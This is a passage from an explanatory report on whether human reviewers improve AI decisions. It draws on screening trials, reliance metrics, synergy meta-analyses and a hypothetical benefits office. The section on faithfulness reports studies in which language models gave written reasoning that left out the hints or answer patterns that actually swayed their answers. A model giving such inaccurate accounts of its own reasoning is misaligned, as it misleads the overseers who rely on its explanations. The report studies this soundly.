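The simulated workflow would miss the cancers that radiologists found against the software's advice. In the AI group, radiologists took 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged normal to a consensus meeting and found 20 cancers, about one for every 400 examinations discussed. A programme could reasonably decide that those meetings are worth holding or that the time would do more good elsewhere, but it should not expect to save 57% of its reading time. The tag covered 59% of examinations in the AI group, but on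 the mean times above, those examinations took up only about 46% of the reading time because they were quicker to read than the rest. The benefits office had the same gap for the same reason.

### Seventeen ways to use one tool

Where the software is used in the process can matter as much as its accuracy. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 ways of using one AI tool, based on the examinations of 10,889 women around Aberdeen, Scotland. Only one ran live, and the researchers calculated the results of the other 16 from the tool's outputs and the human readers' decisions.

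The live arrangement added work because every woman still had the usual double reading, and arbiters reviewed the images again if the tool recommended a recall that the human readers had not made. They did this for 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Most of these extra reviews took no more than half a minute, but human readings rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

To save work as well, the researchers modelled a combination in which the tool would replace the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall the woman, and the arbiters would still do their extra review. They had named this arrangement in advance as the main one. It would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls and 31% fewer human readings.

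The 31% saving assumes that one arbiter does each extra review, while in Aberdeen two or three people decided together. With two arbiters the saving is 25%, and with three it is 19%, so a hospital's staffing rule alone could remove more than a third of the saving. The tool also could not read 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use, for example because the images were not of a kind it was built to handle. Those women would still need two human readers, and counting them lowers the 31% to about 28%.

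The largest saving among the 17, 44%, came from letting the tool replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, on both recalls and clear results, without the extra look. That arrangement would have missed one cancer that routine reading caught.

de Vries and colleagues point out that their simulations assume people read just as well when the workload changes. A first reader who knows that no colleague will look at the same images might become more careful and slower, or might recall more women to be safe. Neither would appear in a calculation based on decisions that the reader made with a colleague behind her.

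### More arbitration and more follow-up

Replacing the second reader with software in every case halves the number of human readings. The effect on total work then depends on what happens when the software and the remaining reader disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* measured the change in arbitrations at two London centres with different rules. One centre sends a case to arbitration only when its two readers disagree. With AI as the second reader, its arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%). The other centre arbitrates every proposed recall, even when both readers agree, and its arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%).

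The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings, so by their estimate the 1,267 additional arbitrations at the centre with the 142% increase took as much time as 6,335 readings. That is more than a quarter of the 23,019 readings that AI had saved there. The researchers calculated a net reduction in reading time of 36% at this centre and 44% at the other. These are percentages of the time that initial readings used to take, excluding the old arbitrations. Including those arbitrations in the old workload, which seems fairer, gives reductions of about 33% and 34%.

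The new work also differs from the old. Arbiters in the study worked in pairs and had to reach a joint opinion. Of the 8,732 cases they judged, 8,148 had no cancer, so they were looking for a few cancers among many suspicious but harmless images. According to the study, different professional groups may do the reading and the arbitration. A service could then free one group's time and overload another, even though its total workload falls.

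Even a large cut in reading can save only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. The centres had 70.7 full-time positions for radiologists, and reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of them, or 9%. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every woman, it would save half of that time, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. It would not reduce their other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms. Hovda and colleagues call the effect low to moderate. Their estimate is fairly generous, because they allowed a full minute for each reading, although the logged average was 41 seconds.

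More recalls could cancel even this saving. Norwegian centres schedule an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman they call back, the same time as 60 screen readings. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 working years, compared with the 3.3 that AI had saved. On the same figures, AI would break even at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

The likelihood of such an increase depends on how the clinic uses the AI. In an earlier MASAI report covering about 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 2.15% of the AI group and 2.04% of the control group, a difference that would hardly affect the calculation. By contrast, Sossavi and colleagues include a German simulation in which the clinic recalls any woman flagged by either the radiologist or the software. Recalls rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, but this is an upper limit because the simulation had no consensus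 meeting to filter out false alarms.

Their meta-analysis combines 13 studies with about a million examinations. Overall, the arrangements with AI found as many cancers as conventional reading, but they differed widely in how much work they saved. According to the abstract, triage, in which the number of people who read an examination depends on a risk score, cuts initial readings by 44% to 70%, but the review's table includes an American triage study with a cut of only 19%. In the studies where AI replaced a reader, the change in arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall to a 305% rise.

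| Arrangement | Human readings | Arbitrations or consensus meetings |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI: risk score decides between one and two readers | −44% | about the same |
| PRAIM simulation: nobody reads "normal" examinations | −57% | −19% |
| GEMINI: main arrangement, with one to three arbiters | −31% to −19% | part of the readings figure |
| London centres: AI replaces the second reader | −50% | +142% and +22% |
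| Sossavi and colleagues: triage studies | −19% to −70% | −29% to about the same |
| Sossavi and colleagues: AI replaces one reader | −23% to −50% | −21% to +305% |

The 305% comes from an Australian simulation in which 15 more examinations in every 100 went to arbitration. With a threshold that made the software flag fewer women, the rise was 113%, or 5 more in every 100. So part of this spread reflects settings that a clinic can change, and a clinic that adjusts the threshold using its own past cases can avoid the largest increases. According to the review, only two of the 13 studies observed AI in live screening, and most of the others reconstructed the results from old records. Researchers can count the disagreements between software and radiologist in such a reconstruction, but they have to guess how arbiters would have resolved them.

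Triage looks like the better model for the benefits office. The office would use the AI system to determine how much human attention each application gets, instead of counting the system's output as a vote on every application and paying people to resolve disagreements.

### When the AI system's output is text

Time savings measured in medical screening may overstate how much time AI saves in office work. A radiologist can take in a "normal" tag or a box around a shadow at a glance, but a caseworker or referee who receives a page of reasons must read it and, to check whether it is right, compare it with the file.

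In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's own staff, who delegate much of their work to AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers calculated that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

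The reading load varies greatly between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the report, puts the weekly reading time at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week. The calculation converts the agents' output into words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the 26 hours in legal and policy work correspond to about 390,000 words.

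Nobody at Anthropic reads all of this, and much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read. The figures also cover only reading, and a lawyer who checks a clause against the contract it came from will go far more slowly than 250 words a minute. The company is describing its own product, as used by its own enthusiastic staff, whose jobs have little in common with deciding benefits claims. Still, the calculation makes it hard to believe an organisation that lets AI write at this volume and says a person reads everything before it takes effect.

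A benefits office would produce less text, but it has less time to spare. Suppose each of the 400 applications that go to reviewers comes with a 750-word rationale. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes three minutes per case and 1,200 minutes a week, which reduces the office's saving from 38% to 26%. If a supervisor also arbitrates the 40 proposed overrides, the saving falls to 18%. The clerks in Los Angeles, who have about four minutes per file, would use all of that time to read 1,000 words.

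The reasons might save more time than they take to read if they told the reviewer where to look. A rationale that directs her to the severance payment on the last payslip could save more than three minutes of searching. Worledge and colleagues' Los Angeles study is also relevant to how much time such pointers save. A rationale that only restates the file would add reading time unless the reviewer stopped reading the file, in which case the office would save time but lose the independent check.

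Managing the agents also takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* calls this "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, though this does not measure the share of their working hours. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

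Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein objects that the report doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle program does cost much less than an idle employee. But the waiting does show that people's attention limits how much gets done. One engineer also complained that agents present trivial and serious problems with the same urgency. Employees therefore have to work out which request deserves attention before they can start on any of them, and a count of completed tasks leaves out that work. A benefits office would have the same trouble if all 400 of its files arrived with warnings in the same tone.

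None of these figures compares the time that similar people take over similar tasks with and without AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, from 2025, the company's engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. People's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. An office could get better evidence by randomly assigning files to reviewers with or without the AI system's output and timing each case from opening to final decision, including any arbitration.

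The survey suggests that saved time goes into more work. The same could happen at the benefits office, which now spends 6,200 minutes of staff time on every 1,000 applications, not counting time spent on reading rationales and on arbitration. If it kept its staff and used their 10,000 minutes a week to clear a backlog, it could handle about 1,600 applications a week, which would help people waiting for money. But the reviewers would decide about 645 hard cases a week in the same hours they used to spend on 400 hard cases and 600 easy ones. Their timesheets would not change, so the office would have to ask them whether the job had become harder, using the NASA-TLX or a similar questionnaire.

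## When relying on the AI is appropriate

Each of the 400 applications that still reach the benefits office's reviewers comes with a recommendation from the AI system. A reviewer who always follows the recommendation only delays the decision, and one who always ignores it gains nothing when the system is right. Most reviewers follow some recommendations and not others, and the figures an office can collect most easily are a poor measure of how well they choose.

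### Trust, agreement and compliance

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system is therefore a weak substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice (*r* = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people.

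Agreement is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. An office can calculate it from its records, but it includes cases that the reviewer would have decided the same way without help. Compliance means following the recommendation without judging whether it is right. A reviewer who complies and one who agrees after careful review leave identical records. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not distinguish compliance from careful agreement either.

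According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives people credit for agreement that the AI had no part in. Their method records the reviewer's own decision first, then shows her the recommendation and lets her revise. They count only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start:

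- Relative AI reliance is the share of the reviewer's own errors that she corrects by following right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that she resists when her own first decision was right.

### A hundred applications, decided twice

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 applications, each to be paid or refused, and then sees the AI system's recommendation on each.

| First decision and recommendation | Cases | What the reviewer does next | Right in the end |
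|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Keeps her decision | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the reviewer right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps her decision | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 84 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She was right in 75% of cases alone and 84% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 85%. If she had always chosen correctly between her own answer and the AI's, she would have been right in 95%.

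She agrees with the AI in 91% of cases. That includes the five cases that both got wrong, because with only two possible outcomes, two wrong answers must match. She caught four of the AI's 15 errors, but a manager might take the 91% as a sign that she and the system are both doing well.

The example also provides a test of whether she improves on the AI system. When there are two possible outcomes, a reviewer raises accuracy above the AI's own level only if more than half of her overrides are right. The test does not depend directly on her own accuracy. She overrode the AI nine times, and was right four times and wrong five times. If she had accepted everything, the office would have made one fewer error and saved her time.

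Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both necessary measures, because a reviewer who always keeps their first answer scores well on self-reliance without any skill. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. They concluded that people were good at recognising wrong advice but used right advice too little.

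That conclusion is too generous. A self-reliance of 0.72 means that people accepted wrong advice in 28% of the cases where they had started out right, and they accepted right advice in 30% of the cases where they had started out wrong. These rates are almost equal, so people could barely tell good advice from bad. The reviewer in the example above does better, switching in 75% of the cases where she should and 60% of those where she should not, but she is still far from the possible 95%.

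The experiment was also harder than ordinary use of the same software. The AI model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Nobody could have done well by following it more often. Schemmer and colleagues say that when people cannot detect any of the errors, the most accurate policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average.

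Few offices could calculate either measure today, because both require records of the reviewer's unaided answer and a correct answer established independently, as a learned router does. Neither measure applies to decisions that have no single right answer.

### Do people and AI systems do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expresses the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

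People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for doing better than people alone and "synergy" for doing better than both people alone and AI alone. The reviewer in the example shows augmentation because she rises from 75% to 84%, but not synergy because the AI alone reaches 85%.

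The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Three tasks in one set of experiments used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
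|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both rows, although the analysis did not test it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the benefits office.

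The effects behind these averages varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Choices among fixed options had worse results (*g* = −0.27) than creative tasks (*g* = 0.19, not distinguishable from zero). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The standard is also demanding, because an office must choose between person and machine before it knows which will do better.

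The 2024 analysis covered mostly older predictive software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since examined generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 release contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but only 171 comparisons had measured the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, but extraction errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern in a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the old one.

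Medical studies have the same gap in their evidence. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a customised chatbot scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources if they saw its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher if they saw it second. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87 with AI, although the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Both papers compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. The results support giving clinicians the software, but they do not show whether the software would have done better alone.

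Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the older experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical participant did 30 tasks in one session without any feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31) when people received AI explanations without feedback, and 0.30 when they received both, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48.

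No study in the set varied feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers might explain the difference. But feedback is a plausible explanation, since people can't learn when to distrust a system without finding out when it was wrong. In the benefits office, a reviewer who wrongly approves a refusal usually hears nothing more about it, so she may handle thousands of cases without getting better at spotting bad recommendations.

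### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge a recommendation by treating it as an independent opinion when it rests on evidence they have already weighed. Researchers call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already reflects the key test results, and so counts them twice.

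The man with the severance pay could lose his benefit this way. Suppose payment and refusal start out equally likely to be right. His last payslip favours refusal by 4 to 1. The reviewer phones his old employer, whose account favours payment by 6 to 1. Together, the evidence favours payment by 6 to 4, so she should pay.

The AI system recommends refusal at 4 to 1, based on the payslip but not the call. This gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds again, arrives at 16 to 6 for refusal and turns him down. A weaker program that could barely read payslips might have put the odds at 1.2 to 1, and she would have stayed on the side of payment, at 6 to 4.8. The more capable program does more harm here because it gives more weight to evidence she has already counted.

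Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned this idea into a model in November 2026. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Awareness is how much of that overlap she takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Trust, written β, multiplies the weight that she gives the AI's evidence. At β = 1 she applies no discount, and below 1 she undertrusts it. If *H* and *A* stand for how informative the person's and the AI's evidence are, a person with no awareness of overlap is right with probability Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

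*r* = (*H* + β*A*) / √(2(*H* + β²*A* + 2βλ*A*)).

The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting. If a reviewer with *H* = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, fully trusts an AI that shares 90% of its clues with her, her accuracy falls to 75.1% as *A* rises from 0 to about 0.29. It returns to 76.0% when *A* reaches 0.8. Once *A* passes 1.07, the AI alone is more accurate than the two together.

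Kong and colleagues call these three ranges impairment, complementarity and automation. They would withhold the AI's advice in the first, show it in the second and let the AI decide alone in the third. Lower trust protects people from a weak and redundant AI, but it also lets a strong AI outperform the team sooner. A perfectly rational person would never do worse with the advice than without it.

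The harm in the first range is smaller than the idea suggests, at about one percentage point in this example. Under the formula above, the decline always ends before the AI's evidence is half as informative as the person's. So the model gives no reason to fear that improving an already strong AI will make reviewers less accurate. But reviewers who double count a strong AI's advice lose most of the benefit they could have had from it.

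The researchers estimated the model's quantities using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI. People gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 times the weight a rational person would have.

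| AI model | AI alone | Person with AI | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.13 |

Human involvement therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about three points, while the difference for Llama could easily be chance. A simulated rule that weighed the two sides better followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and scored 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real participants, presumably because the participants could read the weaker model's reasoning and see that it was poor.

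ChatBench doesn't demonstrate harm from double-counting, and the data rule out complete neglect of overlap. At a trust of 0.285, the model predicts impairment only if overlap exceeds about 86%, far more than the researchers measured. Overlap may be closer to that level in benefits review, because the AI system and the reviewer work from the same file. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to high-stakes work, and an office would have to measure its own overlap.

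### Too little reliance and too much

The low weight in ChatBench is evidence of under-reliance, and radiologists have shown something similar. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average. His team attributed this to the radiologists giving its output too little weight. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and its uncertain recommendations made performance worse.

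Expert trivia players also erred mainly towards caution. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. The share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5% when one AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer. The players seem to have taken this agreement as confirmation, much as a reviewer might when a recommendation matches her first impression.

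In other experiments, people followed bad advice most of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong recommendations in only 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) re-analysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people who received AI advice that they could not question or discuss. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. People with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew when to follow it.

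These findings are compatible, because one person can rely too little on right advice and too much on wrong advice. The reviewer in the worked example rejects right advice five times and accepts wrong advice six times. Asking her to be more sceptical would not solve this. Suppose she kept her own answer in six of the ten cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 12 of the 20 where she was wrong and the AI was right. She would catch two more AI errors but lose three good corrections, and her accuracy would fall from 84% to 83%. She needs to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and a general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, does not teach her that.

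Riedl and Weidmann also found that people's readiness to defer varied almost as much as their judgement. Office averages of 0.75 and 0.40 could come from ten similar reviewers, or from five who accept nearly everything and five who argue with it, and these groups need different help.

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. The radiologists and trivia players, who knew their subjects, tended to rely on the AI too little. Two groups are too few to establish that expertise is the reason, but an office should not assume that its experienced caseworkers will behave like crowdworkers.

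### The accuracy argument against human review

If an AI system is more accurate than its reviewers, and reviewers make its decisions worse, an office that cares about applicants should apparently stop asking people to review those decisions. The *g* of −0.54 and the ChatBench results for GPT-4o support this argument, which has grown stronger since those experiments because current models are far more capable than GPT-4o.

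The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make before her review stops improving the results. Suppose the AI is right in 97 of 100 cases, and the reviewer alone would be right in two of the other three. Even if she corrects both of those errors, wrongly overriding two correct recommendations would cancel the gain. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the systems will eventually do better alone.

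The argument nevertheless needs more than two accuracy figures. It makes assumptions about how far the errors coincide. An AI system that is right in 85% of cases and a reviewer who is right in 75% could divide 100 cases in very different ways:

| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the reviewer right | Both wrong | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She shares all its errors | 75 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 85% |
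| The worked example | 65 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| They never err together | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 100% |

She cannot improve on the AI in the first row, however carefully she works, but in the last row she could in principle correct all of its errors. If her errors and the AI's were statistically independent, she would be right in about 11 of the 15 cases the AI gets wrong, which is close to the worked example. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of clinicians and AI models did better than either alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because the clinicians and the models made different mistakes.

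That benefit depends on the reviewer and the AI making separate judgements. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements, but much less understood when people interact with the AI's output. A reviewer who reads the recommendation first, or who finds the rationale persuasive, may adopt the AI's errors. She then moves towards the first row, even if she would have been a useful check when deciding alone.

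The argument also depends on average accuracy applying to the cases reviewers see. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial, people were right on 75.1% of all sentences individually and 80.6% by majority vote, both well below the AI. But sending them the sentences on which the AI had low confidence raised overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues raised it further, to 91.3%, by also showing people search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict.

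The benefits office has already made a similar selection. If its AI system is right on 90% of all 1,000 applications and on 99% of the 600 it closes, it is right on only 76.5% of the 400 that go to reviewers. A reviewer who is right on 80% of those 400 is more accurate on them than the system, even though 80% is lower than the system's advertised 90%.

The AI's average accuracy can also depend on how researchers measure it. Riedl and Weidmann used the same ChatBench experiment as Kong and colleagues, but put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71%, compared with Kong and colleagues' 88.4%, and found that people working with it did better than 71%. Kong and colleagues had kept only exchanges in which the AI committed to a definite answer, which probably explains much of the gap. Because the baseline affects whether people appear to raise or lower accuracy, an office should ask how a vendor measured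 its system before accepting that reviewers make it worse.

Finally, the argument is based on the assumption that review should produce as many correct decisions as possible, but some errors are more serious than others. Suppose the four AI errors that the reviewer catches would have made families lose their homes, and the five she introduces are small overpayments. Her review is still worthwhile, even though accuracy falls from 85% to 84%. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that comparing people with and without AI makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

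But claiming that review serves another purpose doesn't excuse doing it badly. If the office tells applicants that a person protects them from the machine's mistakes, her review should be judged by the share of mistakes she catches, which is low at 4 of 15. The office should not present her signature as a check on accuracy if she is there to hear applicants and explain decisions.

The argument also does not show that removing the reviewer is the best alternative. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In the October 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they did not establish that dividing the task caused those results.

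An office can start to check whether its reviewers improve on the AI's decisions by having a second person decide a random sample of the overridden cases again, without knowing which decision was the AI's. If most of the overrides were right, the reviewers are raising accuracy on the cases they see, even if they would be less accurate than the AI when working unaided, but if most were wrong, they are lowering it.

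## Written rationales and their power to persuade

The benefits office's reviewers need help deciding which recommendations to follow and which to override. The usual attempt to help them is a rationale, a free-text account of why the AI system recommends an outcome. The rationale for the man with the severance pay might read: "The latest payslip shows income above the monthly limit. The applicant does not meet the financial conditions, so the office should refuse the claim."

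The case for showing a reviewer this text rests on four assumptions:

- The text reflects what produced the recommendation.
- She reads it.
- The reasons for a wrong recommendation look worse than the reasons for a right one.
- She acts on the difference, and so overrides more of the wrong recommendations without also overriding more of the right ones.

The evidence for all four is weak, with one important exception. Written reasons can help when they make a recommendation easy to check.

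### Does the text reflect how the AI system decided?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that led the AI system to its output. A faithful explanation can still be wrong. If the system really did add the man's severance pay to his wages, the rationale is faithful even though adding it was a mistake. But if the system would have recommended paying the same claim from someone with a different surname, the rationale is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, because it omits the surname, which affected the outcome.

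To test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer, researchers change one feature of the input. If the answer changes and the explanation never mentions that feature, it has left out a cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they rearranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and gave other reasons for it in their step-by-step explanations, which almost never mentioned the pattern.

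Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so an office should not expect the same rates from its own system. It can measure the rate by changing the surname or nationality on copies of old files, running them again, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change when the answer differs.

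The order in which a model writes its verdict and explanation also matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave its verdict before explaining it, so the written explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles collects its quotations before it writes a recommendation, so the evidence can influence the recommendation, though it may not.

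Lane, Boussioux and colleagues go further in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describing rationales as plausible narratives that offer no genuine insight into how the model works. They did not test this claim, and the hint experiment supports a weaker one, since the models sometimes mentioned the hint.

Faithfulness matters most to an office that files the rationale as its official reason for a decision. Even an unfaithful rationale can serve as a justification, because a supervisor can check whether the man's income was above the limit, and whether that is a ground for refusal, without knowing anything about the model. But it is poor evidence of why the system treated him that way. An auditor who suspected that the system disadvantaged foreign applicants could read ten thousand rationales about income and missing documents and find no sign of it. She would need the original files, the instructions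 and the exact version of the model to rerun each case with a different nationality.

The record becomes even less reliable if the reviewer adopts the rationale as her own. She may have approved the refusal because the payslip looked odd to her, or because she had three minutes left. The file would then contain reasons that may not have influenced either the system or her.

### Do reviewers read it?

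An office can't easily make its reviewers read the rationales it gives them. *Explanations on Mute*, an article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a lending experiment by Harvard professor Alex Chan in which people often declined to see an AI system's explanation when it was available. The article contrasts this finding with the 85% of businesses that believe transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust. An office that shows rationales only on request should expect that many reviewers won't open them.

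Putting the explanation on the main screen does not ensure that people read it or check the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking test of a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Three participants missed the explanations entirely and two found them too text-heavy. On average, the explanations drew attention away from the shift plan, which participants needed to judge the advice, so reading seems to have replaced some of the checking. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were, although four participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

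Other experiments probably overstate how much reviewers would read at work, where a caseworker with a queue of files can scroll to the end of a rationale. Marusich and colleagues made their rationales appear word by word to discourage skimming. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) did the same in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* and also disabled the decision buttons for five seconds.

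### Do bad reasons look worse than good ones?

A rationale gives a careful reader useful information only if it is less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose a reviewer finds the rationale convincing for 90% of the AI system's right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. For the 400 applications that still reach the office's reviewers, a convincing rationale raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 76.5% to only about 79%. If 30% of the wrong recommendations came with convincing rationales instead, the chance would rise to 91%. The reviewer would feel equally convinced in both cases, so she could not tell from the text which rate applied.

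Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, and to explain the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. In 111 of 116 cases the prediction was the same in all three styles, so how confident the explanation sounded depended on the instruction and hardly at all on the strength of the evidence.

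They then recruited 320 people, who saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one type of rationale. Each person decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with a neutral rationale than with none. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme version added little, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had expected people to rely on the AI more as the rationales became more persuasive. Since the neutral rationale influenced people at least as much as the others, an office can't stop rationales from swaying its reviewers by asking the model to sound neutral.

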